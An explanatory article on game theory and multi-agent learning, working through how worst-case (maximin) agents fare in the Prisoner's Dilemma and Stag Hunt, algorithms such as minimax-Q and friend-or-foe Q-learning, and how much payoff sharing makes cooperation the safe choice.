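# How agents that expect hostility can still find cooperation

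## What does it mean to assume that the other agent will act against you?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One of its oldest rules is to compare the worst result each available action could have and take the action whose worst result is best. A person, firm or computer program that follows this rule is a worst-case agent. It acts as if its counterpart were out to harm it. The rule guarantees the agent a minimum result that it can work out in advance, which is attractive to anyone who has to deal with strangers. However, two worst-case agents may pass up a joint action that would leave both better off.

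### Games, payoffs and two examples

A game consists of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every agent under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number for how much the agent values the result, everything considered, though people often misread it as money or territory. An agent may also choose between actions at random, for instance by tossing a coin. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy and score it by its average payoff.

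Most of the argument about caution and cooperation relies on two small games. The payoffs below are on a scale from 0 to 1 and come from *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). In each cell, the first number is the row agent's payoff and the second is the column agent's.

Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
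|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Stag Hunt:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | 0, 3/4 |
| Defect | 3/4, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who must work together to bring down a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays 1 instead of 3/4 against a cooperator and 1/4 instead of 0 against a defector, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The Stag Hunt has an equilibrium at mutual cooperation and another at mutual defection. (There is also a mixed one, in which each agent cooperates half the time and averages 1/2.)

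An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is an equilibrium in both games, but it is not Pareto-efficient, since both agents would prefer mutual cooperation.

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) use "greed" and "fear" to name what pulls agents away from cooperation. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited while cooperating. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both, while the Stag Hunt contains only fear, because an agent whose partner cooperates earns 3/4 by defecting and 1 by cooperating.

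### Zero-sum and mixed-motive games

In a zero-sum game between two agents, whatever one gains the other loses. The standard example is matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each name heads or tails, and Alice wins if they match and Bob wins if they don't. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* explains why the name is slightly misleading. Multiplying all of Alice's payoffs by 100 doesn't change her preferences, so the game is the same, but the payoffs no longer add up to a constant. The important property is that no outcome is better for both agents than another. The essay also warns against calling a situation zero-sum because some resource in it is fixed. An election hands out a fixed amount of political power, but the voters and even the candidates may all prefer some results to others.

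Games of pure common interest are at the opposite end, where whatever is good for one agent is good for all. All games in between are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one example. The Stag Hunt is a less obvious one, since both agents like mutual cooperation best, but an agent that defects alone does better than the partner that cooperated. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, virtually all dealings between people are mixed-motive, including those within a family or a sports team.

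Pure conflict is also rare among possible games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two agents with two actions each can face when only the ranking of outcomes matters. In the overwhelming majority, the agents have some common interest. Hughes and colleagues drew 1,000 two-agent games at random and found very few in which the payoffs came close to a constant sum. Machine-learning research has nonetheless leaned towards conflict. Dafoe and colleagues roughly estimate that 10 to 15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent work are to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

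### The security value

The floor that a worst-case agent can guarantee itself is its security value, also known as the maximin value. For agent *i* it is

$$v_i = \max_{\sigma_i} \min_{\sigma_{-i}} E[u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the agent's own strategy, $\sigma_{-i}$ is the counterpart's, and $E[u_i]$ is the agent's average payoff. For each of its own strategies, the agent first finds the counterpart strategy that would give it the lowest average payoff. It then picks the strategy whose lowest payoff is highest.

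Suppose the agent cooperates with probability *p*. In both tables, the other agent does the most harm by defecting. The agent then gets 0 when it cooperates and 1/4 when it defects, for an average of (1 − *p*)/4. This average is highest at *p* = 0, so the security value is 1/4 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and the agent secures it by always defecting.

The security value is the least an agent can guarantee itself, and its actual payoff may be higher. An agent that plans for the worst case but meets a cooperator gets 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3/4 in the Stag Hunt.

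### Where worst-case play is sound

In matching pennies, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, Alice averages 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, whatever Bob does, and Bob can hold her to 1/2 by tossing one too, whatever she does. The 1/2 she can guarantee is also the most she can get against a competent opponent, so she gives up nothing by being cautious. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the most that one side can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other side can hold it. In equilibrium, each side must therefore get exactly the value it can guarantee. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that an agent receiving less should switch to a strategy that guarantees the value, and if it were receiving more, its opponent should switch to one that holds it to the value.

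In a zero-sum game, assuming hostility is accurate, because an opponent that cares only about its own payoff will try to minimise the agent's. Hughes and colleagues note that the agent doesn't need to study its opponent or adapt to it. However, the agent gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent. For example, if Alice chooses by flipping a coin, she wins only half the time even when Bob always says heads.

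Cooperation becomes possible in a zero-sum game when there are three players instead of two, because two of them can gain at the expense of the third. Hughes and colleagues sampled 1,000 symmetric three-player zero-sum games and had one player follow a fixed policy. In 54% of the games, at least one fixed policy left the other two players in a social dilemma, a type of game that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

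### What is lost in mixed-motive games

A worst-case agent in a mixed-motive game makes the same calculation, but the opponent it assumes is now fictional. That opponent's only aim is to lower the agent's payoff, while the real counterpart has aims of its own. In the Stag Hunt, a counterpart that defects on a cooperator lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and its own by 1/4. Only a spiteful or frightened agent would do that. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harmful action is also the profitable one, so the worst-case agent correctly predicts what a selfish counterpart will do but is wrong about its motive.

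Two worst-case agents each get 1/4 in both games. That is 1/2 less than they would each get from mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 3/4 less in the Stag Hunt. Fear alone causes the loss in the Stag Hunt, but an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be tempted to defect even without fear.

Outside zero-sum games, worst-case play doesn't always leave agents worse off than equilibrium play. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, compared the two in all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which two agents have three actions each and rank all nine outcomes without ties. A third of these games have exactly one equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. Within that third, two worst-case agents reach the equilibrium in 72.72% of games, both do worse than in equilibrium in 23.42%, and both do better in 3.86%. The count gives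 every possible ranking equal weight, so it doesn't measure how often worst-case play leaves agents worse off in real situations.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven give an example in which caution can help. Two rivals each divide an endowment between arms and production, and each takes a share of the total output in proportion to its arms. In equilibrium, both put half of their endowment into arms. A worst-case agent assumes its rival has put everything into arms, and its best response is to put in only about 41%. Two worst-case agents therefore produce more, and each ends up with about 59% of an endowment instead of 50%. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also prove that when each agent has only two actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, worst-case play can never give both agents more than they would get in every equilibrium.

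### Assumed hostility and actual hostility

None of this requires either agent to be hostile. Two worst-case agents in the Stag Hunt both want the stag, and neither gains from the other's failure, but each calculates as if the other will act against it.

An agent may have different reasons for calculating this way. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) suggests that the agent either believes its opponent really aims to minimise its payoff or cares about worst-case guarantees for their own sake. Evidence that the counterpart is probably friendly can correct a mistaken belief, but it need not change a preference for guarantees. An agent may also calculate this way because it doesn't know the other side's payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that an agent needs to know only its own payoffs to find its worst-case strategy, while equilibrium reasoning also requires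 some knowledge of the other side's.

### Four forms of the assumption

The assumption comes in several strengths, and results that hold for one often fail for another.

The strongest form of this assumption is an adversary that can choose any action, as in the security-value formula. Michael Littman brought it into machine learning in 1994 with an algorithm called minimax-Q. In every situation it meets, the algorithm learns to estimate the long-run reward for each pair of actions, its own and its opponent's. It then chooses the mixed strategy that does best against the most damaging reply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a drawback of the algorithm, which is that it keeps to the equilibrium strategy even against opponents it could exploit.

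A limited adversary may distort the counterpart's expected behaviour, but it pays for every distortion. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, score a strategy $x_i$ against an expected partner $x_{-i}$ as

$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i, x_{-i}) = \inf_{p} \left[ U_i(x_i, p) + \frac{1}{\tau} KL(p, x_{-i}) \right]$$

The adversary picks a behaviour *p* that lowers the agent's average payoff $U_i$, and the infimum is in effect the lowest value the adversary can reach. The KL term, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is zero if *p* matches the expected behaviour and grows as *p* moves away from it. The number τ sets the agent's degree of pessimism, called strategic risk aversion. As τ approaches zero, the adversary can barely depart from the expected behaviour, so the agent trusts its expectations,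 whereas it plans for the worst case as τ grows without limit.

In the Stag Hunt, suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate nine times in ten. When the agent considers cooperating, an adversary raises the chance that the partner defects from 10% to about 23% if τ = 1, and to about 94% if τ = 5. If the agent must choose one action outright, cooperating scores higher than defecting only when τ is below about 2.9.

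The third form is a probability that the partner is an adversary. The agent gives one weight to the hypothesis that the partner will behave in some ordinary or even friendly way, and another to the hypothesis that it will do the most damaging thing possible. Roman and colleagues prove a bound for payoffs between 0 and 1. If the agent gives the friendly hypothesis a weight of at most ε and chooses its best strategy accordingly, its average payoff cannot fall more than ε below its security value, even if the partner is an adversary. In a single round of the Stag Hunt, an agent whose friendly hypothesis is that the partner will cooperate should cooperate once that hypothesis has a weight above 1/2. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it should defect whatever the weight. Littman's later friend-or-foe-Q algorithm is the extreme case, in which the agent knows in advance whether it faces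 an adversary or a collaborator, according to *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

The last form, the worst case within a hypothesis, comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose surroundings are too complicated to model in full. A hypothesis in this theory rules out some behaviour by other agents and leaves the rest open. In *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, the value of a hypothesis is the best payoff the agent can guarantee even if the others do the most damaging thing the hypothesis permits.

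Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Under the hypothesis "my partner repeats whatever I did last", a patient agent can secure an average of 3/4 per round by always cooperating. Another hypothesis allows the partner to do anything, and under it the agent can secure only 1/4, its security value. The agent drops a hypothesis when its partner does something the hypothesis rules out. The second hypothesis rules out nothing, so the agent can always fall back on it. The agent can therefore be pessimistic about everything it doesn't know and still expect to do well with a partner.

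### When cooperation emerges

Cooperation emerges if the agents reach it through their own choices or learning, with no outside party dictating the action. Dafoe and colleagues separate the perspective of an individual agent trying to do well among others from that of a planner who shapes a whole population through policies and institutions. The two can mix, as when a designer gives each agent a stake in the other's result and then leaves them alone. If the agents settle on cooperation, it has emerged, but partly because the designer changed the payoffs, so the result is little evidence of what the same agents would do under the original ones. Contracts and punishment are a separate case. Agents may sign a contract freely, as the learning agents of Hughes and colleagues do when they form alliances, but enforcement then holds them to the agreed action.

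## Why do agents that expect the worst fail to cooperate?

Two agents that expect the worst will both defect in the Stag Hunt and in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, each defects only because it expects the other to, so an agent that trusts its partner enough will cooperate. Trust isn't enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent does better by defecting even when its partner cooperates.

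### Fear and temptation

Suppose an agent believes that its partner will cooperate with probability *q*. With the Stag Hunt payoffs given earlier, cooperating earns *q* on average and defecting earns 1/4 + *q*/2, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 1/2. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3*q*/4 and defecting earns 3*q*/4 + 1/4. Defecting therefore earns 1/4 more whatever the agent believes about its partner.

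The same comparison works for other payoffs. Let *R* be the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection, *T* the payoff from defecting on a cooperator and *S* the payoff from cooperating with a defector. Cooperating is better if

$$q(R - T) > (1 - q)(P - S)$$

The difference *P* − *S* is what an agent loses by cooperating alone, and it measures fear. In the Stag Hunt, *R* is larger than *T*, so a high enough *q* always satisfies the condition. No *q* satisfies it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because *T* is larger than *R*.

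Pessimism doesn't always discourage cooperation, because a game can also contain temptation without fear. *Cooperating to show that you care* gives the example of two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather leave the shoveling to the other, but the worst outcome is that nobody shovels, so a worst-case agent shovels.

Fear can stop an agent that is much less pessimistic than a worst-case agent. Suppose it expects an ordinary partner to cooperate 90% of the time, but gives a weight *w* to the possibility that the partner is an adversary that always defects. The overall chance of cooperation is then 0.9(1 − *w*), and the agent's average payoffs are:

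| Weight on adversary | Chance of cooperation | Stag Hunt: cooperate | Stag Hunt: defect | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate | Prisoner's Dilemma: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.925 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 4/9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the Stag Hunt, the agent stops cooperating once *w* exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. In other versions of the game, a lower *w* is enough. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses a version in which the payoffs are 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating alone. Cooperating is then the better choice only if the partner cooperates with a probability above 2/3, and the same agent stops cooperating once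 *w* exceeds about 26%.

### Minimax-Q

The minimax-Q algorithm mentioned earlier is a worst-case version of Q-learning, a method that lets a single agent find out by trial and error how much reward each action brings in the long run. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built it by changing one step of that method. Littman's version is for two agents that move through a series of situations, called states. In each state both agents act, the learner receives a reward, and the game moves on. The algorithm works as follows:

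1. The agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) of its long-run reward if it takes action *a* in state *s* while its opponent takes action *o*. It also keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of what being in state *s* is worth.
2. It usually acts according to its current mixed strategy, but sometimes acts at random so that it tries everything.
3. After receiving a reward *r* and arriving in a new state *s*′, it moves its old estimate towards what it has just experienced:

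$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,[r + \gamma V(s')]$$

4. It recalculates its strategy π for state *s*, and the value of the state, by assuming the most damaging reply:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,o)$$

Here α is the learning rate, which falls over time, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary Q-learning ignores the opponent's action and sets *V*(*s*) to the highest *Q* in the state.

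In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he couldn't at first prove that the estimates settle on the right values. He and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that they do in every two-player zero-sum game, as long as the agent keeps trying every combination of actions and the learning rate falls at a suitable speed. *A Generalized Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar, 2019) proves convergence for a broader family of algorithms. Its proof uses the fact that a payoff table's worst-case value can't change by more than the largest change in any of its entries. Since γ shrinks every error in the value of the next state, repeated updates bring the estimates closer to the right values. According to *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (2024), minimax-Q remains a standard way to compute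 equilibrium strategies for zero-sum games of this kind.

Littman (1994) acknowledges that cooperation can't be studied in zero-sum games alone. An agent can also run his algorithm in other games, but in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) consider it poorly motivated there.

Suppose two minimax-Q agents play the Stag Hunt repeatedly, and each acts at random in 20% of rounds, as Littman's learners did. Once both have settled on defecting, each still cooperates by chance in 10% of rounds, and both cooperate in about 1%, so they learn that mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1. But they keep defecting, because step 4 scores cooperation by its worst possible payoff, which is 0. With γ = 0.9, each agent values the rest of the game at 2.5, while lasting mutual cooperation would be worth 10. More experience doesn't help, because the agents' estimates of the payoffs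 are already correct.

### Friend-or-Foe Q-learning

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, added a second way of valuing a state. Against a "foe", the agent uses the minimax formula above. With a "friend", it uses

$$V(s) = \max_{a,\,o} Q(s,a,o)$$

An agent that treats its partner as a friend finds the highest entry in its table, chooses its own action from that entry, and relies on the partner to choose the matching one. In the Stag Hunt, the highest entry is mutual cooperation, so two such agents get 1 each. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0.

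In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's highest payoff is 1, which it gets by defecting on a cooperator. An agent that treats its partner as a friend will therefore defect and expect the partner to cooperate anyway. Two such agents get 1/4 each, the same as two worst-case agents.

The estimates always converge, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. Shoham and colleagues treat the method as two algorithms for two classes of game. The friend version is for games in which one combination of actions is best for every agent. The foe version is for games with a saddle point, an equilibrium at which neither agent is harmed if the other switches. The Stag Hunt is in both classes because mutual cooperation is best for everyone and mutual defection is a saddle point. Both versions converge to an equilibrium there, but the agents get 1 if the designer chooses the friend version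 and 1/4 if the designer chooses the foe version.

Christianos and colleagues use a later form of the friend assumption, in which each agent learns as if the others will choose the actions that are best for it. They tested the method on all 21 distinct two-agent, two-action games in which the agents have the same favourite outcomes, and it reached a Pareto-efficient equilibrium in every one. The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't among these games, because each agent's favourite outcome there is to defect while the other cooperates.

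### How distrust confirms itself

A pure worst-case agent never stops assuming that its partner is hostile. An agent that learns from its partner's behaviour can still keep expecting hostility, because that behaviour is partly a response to the same fear.

Two agents in a repeated Stag Hunt each start with a weight of 1/2 on the partner being an adversary. Each expects an ordinary partner to cooperate 90% of the time, as in the table above, and picks the better action for the current round without considering that its partner is also learning. Since 1/2 is above the 4/9 threshold, both defect. An adversary always defects and an ordinary partner defects one time in ten, so by Bayes' rule each defection multiplies the odds of an adversary by ten. Although both agents want the stag, the weight each puts on the other being an adversary rises from 50% to 91% after one round and to 99% after two.

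If both had started with a weight of 0.4, both would have cooperated in the first round. The adversary in this model never cooperates, so each agent would have ruled it out after one round.

One trusting agent may be enough to start cooperation. Suppose the first agent initially gives the adversary hypothesis a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.5. In the first round, the first agent cooperates and gets 0 because the second defects. The second agent sees its partner cooperate and drops the adversary hypothesis. In the second round, the second agent cooperates, but the first defects because it has just seen a defection. The first agent then sees its partner cooperate and drops the hypothesis too, so both cooperate from the third round on.

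Learning agents can similarly end up defecting even if they don't believe they face adversaries. Christianos and colleagues describe agents that begin by acting roughly at random. In their Stag Hunt, cooperating with a random partner earns 2 on average and defecting earns 2.5, so each agent learns to defect a little more often. This makes cooperating even less attractive to its partner, and the process continues until both always defect. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs between 0 and 1, both actions earn exactly 1/2 on average against a random partner, so chance decides whether the agents first drift toward cooperating or defecting.

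### Telling a friend from a foe

An agent can't tell from defection alone whether its partner is hostile or frightened. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) proposes looking at how the partner, or any other part of the agent's environment, reacts to the agent's strategy. A friendly environment changes its behaviour to help the agent, a hostile one changes it to harm the agent, and an indifferent one doesn't react.

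They write this as a single quantity,

$$J = E[U(X,Z)] - \frac{1}{\alpha} KL(P(X), Q(X)) - \frac{1}{\beta} KL(P(Z), Q(Z))$$

where *X* is the agent's action, *Z* is the environment's, and *U* is the agent's payoff. Each side starts from a default strategy *Q* and may move to a new strategy *P*, at a cost that grows with the distance between them. The numbers α and β, which have nothing to do with the learning rate above, set how freely each side can move. The agent chooses its strategy to make *J* as large as possible. If β is positive, the environment does the same, and if β is negative, it makes *J* as small as possible. The limited adversary of Qu and colleagues, described earlier, is the case in which β equals −τ.

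Ortega and Legg illustrate the idea with four slot machines. Each has two arms and secretly puts a reward behind one of them in every round. By default it favours the second arm, with a probability of 0.6. The machines are indifferent (β = 0), friendly (β = 1), hostile (β = −1) and very hostile (β = −2). A player who chooses an arm by coin toss in every round wins half the time on all four. A player who pulls one arm 500 times and then the other 500 times also uses each arm equally often, but is predictable. By Ortega and Legg's formula, this player should win about 50% of rounds on the indifferent machine, 72% on the friendly one, 28% on the hostile one and 13% on the very hostile one.

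Tossing a coin is the worst-case strategy here, but it also makes the four machines look identical. A cautious player is safe from the hostile machines but never discovers the friendly one. Similarly, an agent that always defects in the Stag Hunt never learns how its partner would react to cooperation. Under Ortega and Legg's definition, a partner that defects whatever the agent does is indifferent rather than hostile, so two agents that always defect are indifferent to each other.

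The definition assumes that the environment has information about the agent's strategy, through past experience or "spying", so it fits a familiar partner better than a stranger. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a test of whether a learning agent can detect friendly or hostile intentions and adapt to them. A simple strategy does well in the neutral room, but the agent must randomise in the room with the foe.

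### When people leave the maximin action

People often don't play the action that a worst-case agent would choose. *Sex differences in cooperativeness* reports an experiment in which 194 Buryats in Southern Siberia each played four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with different partners. Defecting is the maximin action, but participants cooperated 45% of the time. Individuals were fairly consistent, with 39% making the same choice in all four rounds and another 43% in three of the four.

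The size of the payoffs strongly affects whether people cooperate. Charles Holt and Monica Capra had people play two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection gave each player 2. When the two payoffs a cooperator could receive averaged 1.5, 17% of players cooperated, compared with 58% when they averaged 4.

Jonathan Leland found a similar pattern in three Stag Hunts in which a cooperator's two possible payoffs averaged 5. When mutual defection paid 2.10, 94% of games ended in mutual cooperation. When it paid 7.90, mutual defection was the most common outcome, at 42%. In the third game, mutual defection paid one player 7.90 and the other 2.10. The most common outcome, at 51%, was that the first player defected while the second cooperated and got nothing.

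In these games, people tended to abandon the maximin action when cooperating would pay more on average than mutual defection, assuming a 50% chance that the other player cooperated. In the Stag Hunt, this is close to ordinary reasoning about risk. Such reasoning can't explain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns more money whatever the other player does. People who cooperated there may have cared about more than their own money, or they may have compared mutual cooperation with mutual defection without considering what they could gain by defecting alone.

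### What a trusting agent can lose

In the Stag Hunt used here, an agent that cooperates gains 1/4 per round over defecting if its partner also cooperates, and loses 1/4 if its partner defects. In many real situations, the possible loss is larger than the gain. *Cooperating to show that you care* gives the example of a mother who trusts her campmates to mind her child. If they fall asleep, the child might fall into the campfire. If the payoff for cooperating alone in the Stag Hunt were −10 instead of 0, an agent should cooperate only if it were almost 98% sure that its partner would too. An agent that expects 90% cooperation would be right to refuse, even if it isn't imagining an adversary.

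Littman's 1994 experiments show how badly a predictable player can do against a capable adversary. Littman trained two players with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning to play a simplified version of soccer on a grid of 20 squares. After a million training steps each, Littman froze their strategies and trained a new challenger to beat each one. The minimax-Q players won 35% and 37.5% of games against their challengers. The Q-learning players won none, because their play was predictable and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence.

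Against a fixed opponent that Littman had written by hand, the two Q-learning players won 76.3% and 26.1% of their games, while the two more cautious minimax-Q players won 53.7% and 48.1%. Both minimax-Q results fell between the two Q-learning results. Since soccer is zero-sum, the experiment doesn't measure how much players lose by being cautious when they could cooperate.

Littman recounts in the retrospective that critics asked why the players had to stop learning before the test. A player that keeps adapting could change its strategy once an opponent began to exploit it. Littman had already answered in the original paper that an opponent could lead such a player to learn a poor strategy and then exploit it.

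The agents that escaped mutual distrust in the repeated Stag Hunt permanently dropped the adversary hypothesis after seeing a single act of cooperation. This leaves them vulnerable to a more patient adversary, which could cooperate once and then always defect. The agent would keep cooperating and get 1/4 less than its security value in every round.

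## How much shared payoff makes cooperation the safe choice?

A worst-case agent can cooperate without trusting anyone if it has a large enough stake in its partner's payoff. With the payoffs used so far, two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma must each give the other a quarter of what they earn. In the Stag Hunt, they must each give a third, even though neither agent gains by exploiting a cooperator.

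### Three ways to share a payoff

The simplest arrangement is a common reward minus a private cost. Every agent receives the same reward for the group's result and pays for its own effort. Qu and colleagues give an example in which two agents choose efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$ to reach a joint target $\bar e$:

$$u_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2 - \bar e)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} e_i^2$$

The first term is the shared reward, which is highest when total effort equals the target, and the second is the agent's own cost. In equilibrium, each agent supplies a third of the target. Both would be better off if each supplied two-fifths, but each ignores the benefit its effort brings to the other. Agents can therefore do too little even when the reward is fully shared, if each bears its own cost.

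Another way is to add a fraction of everyone's total payoff to each agent's own. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give each agent

$$r_i = p_i + a\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n)$$

where $p_i$ is the agent's original payoff and *a* is the welfare fraction. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest *a* at which some outcome with the highest possible total is an equilibrium without randomising.

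Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) instead redistribute the payoffs that already exist. In their reward exchange, each agent keeps a share *s* of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation is still dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the others do. (At exactly that share, an agent may be indifferent.)

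With two agents, these last two arrangements differ only in scale. An agent with a welfare fraction gives its own payoff a weight of 1 + *a* and its partner's a weight of *a*. Under reward exchange, the weights are *s* and 1 − *s*. The agent makes the same choices if the ratios match:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1+a}{a}$$

A welfare fraction of *a* = 1/2 corresponds to each agent keeping a share *s* = 3/4 of its own payoff, and *a* = 1 corresponds to *s* = 2/3. As *a* grows without limit, *s* falls towards 1/2, where the two agents have identical payoffs.

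Willis and colleagues object that the selfishness level doesn't explain where the extra reward comes from. But Apt and Schäfer show that dividing every new payoff by 1 + *an* restores the original total without affecting anyone's choices. For two agents, the rescaled payoffs are the same as those under reward exchange.

A designer can write payoff sharing into the agents' goals, but independent agents need a currency that they all value equally and a binding agreement to pay. The agreement covers only the payments, so the agents still choose their own actions.

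### The thresholds in the two games

Reward exchange changes an agent's payoffs as follows:

| Agent's action, counterpart's action | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3/4 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 − *s* | 3(1 − *s*)/4 |
| Defect, cooperate | *s* | 3*s*/4 |
| Defect, defect | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Neither Willis and colleagues nor Apt and Schäfer work out what a worst-case agent would do, but it follows from this table.

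In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting if *s* < 3/4. Cooperating with a defector is better if 1 − *s* > 1/4, which is the same condition. Cooperation is therefore dominant when *s* is below 3/4. A dominant action also has the best worst-case result, so a worst-case agent will cooperate too. The matching welfare fraction is 1/2.

In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without sharing, but an agent that plans for the worst case considers what happens if its partner defects. Cooperating then earns 3(1 − *s*)/4, which exceeds 1/4 only when *s* is below 2/3 or, equivalently, when the welfare fraction is above 1.

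Willis and colleagues also find self-interest levels of 3/4 and 2/3 for these games, using payoffs four times as large. They argue that the levels stay the same if agents repeat the game a fixed number of times. In the last round, an agent can't affect later play, so it needs the same incentive as in a single game. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

The table below shows the worst result of each action as the agents share more.

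| Share kept | Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperating in the Stag Hunt | Defecting in either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Sharing changes a worst-case agent's choice here because it raises the worst result of cooperating. A cooperator whose partner defects receives part of what the defector earned. Sharing doesn't affect mutual defection, since both agents already earn the same 1/4. The Stag Hunt needs more sharing because a lone defector earns only 3/4 there, compared with 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To match the 1/4 from mutual defection, the cooperator needs a third of the defector's payoff in the Stag Hunt but only a quarter in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

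Only the agent's own stake in its partner's payoff matters for this calculation. Giving the partner a stake in the agent's payoff may make the partner less likely to defect, but a worst-case agent doesn't consider how likely defection is.

### Fear and temptation have separate thresholds

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, calculates how much an agent must care about its partner before it cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let *w* be the weight on the partner's payoff when the agent's own payoff has a weight of 1. Under reward exchange, *w* is (1 − *s*)/*s*. With *R*, *P*, *T* and *S* as defined earlier, the agent needs

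$$w \geq \frac{P-S}{T-P} \;\text{ if it is sure of defection,} \qquad w \geq \frac{T-R}{R-S} \;\text{ if it is sure of cooperation.}$$

The numerators are fear and temptation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, both thresholds are 1/3, so the agent's belief about what its partner will do makes no difference. In the Stag Hunt, the thresholds are 1/2 and −1/4. An agent that is sure its partner will defect should cooperate only if it cares at least half as much about its partner as about itself, while an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate should cooperate even if it is mildly spiteful.

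An agent that is very but not completely pessimistic needs less shared payoff. Suppose it puts a weight of 0.8 on its partner being an adversary and expects an ordinary partner to cooperate 90% of the time. The overall chance that its partner cooperates is then 18%, and the agent will cooperate in the Stag Hunt if it hands over more than about 21% of its payoff, compared with 33% for a worst-case agent.

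The game of Chicken has temptation without fear, like the two drivers in the snowdrift. On the same scale as before, mutual cooperation pays 3/4, mutual defection pays 0, and if only one agent cooperates, it gets 1/4 and the defector gets 1. The three games have these thresholds:

| Game | Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | A worst-case agent cooperates | Cooperation is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
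| Prisoner's Dilemma | *s* below 3/4 | *s* below 3/4 | *s* below 3/4 |
| Stag Hunt | any *s* | *s* below 2/3 | *s* below 2/3 |
| Chicken | *s* below 2/3 | any *s* | *s* below 2/3 |

The selfishness level is based on the first column and the self-interest level on the last. The selfishness level therefore understates how much sharing worst-case agents need in the Stag Hunt, where it is zero, and the self-interest level overstates how much they need in Chicken, where they cooperate without any sharing.

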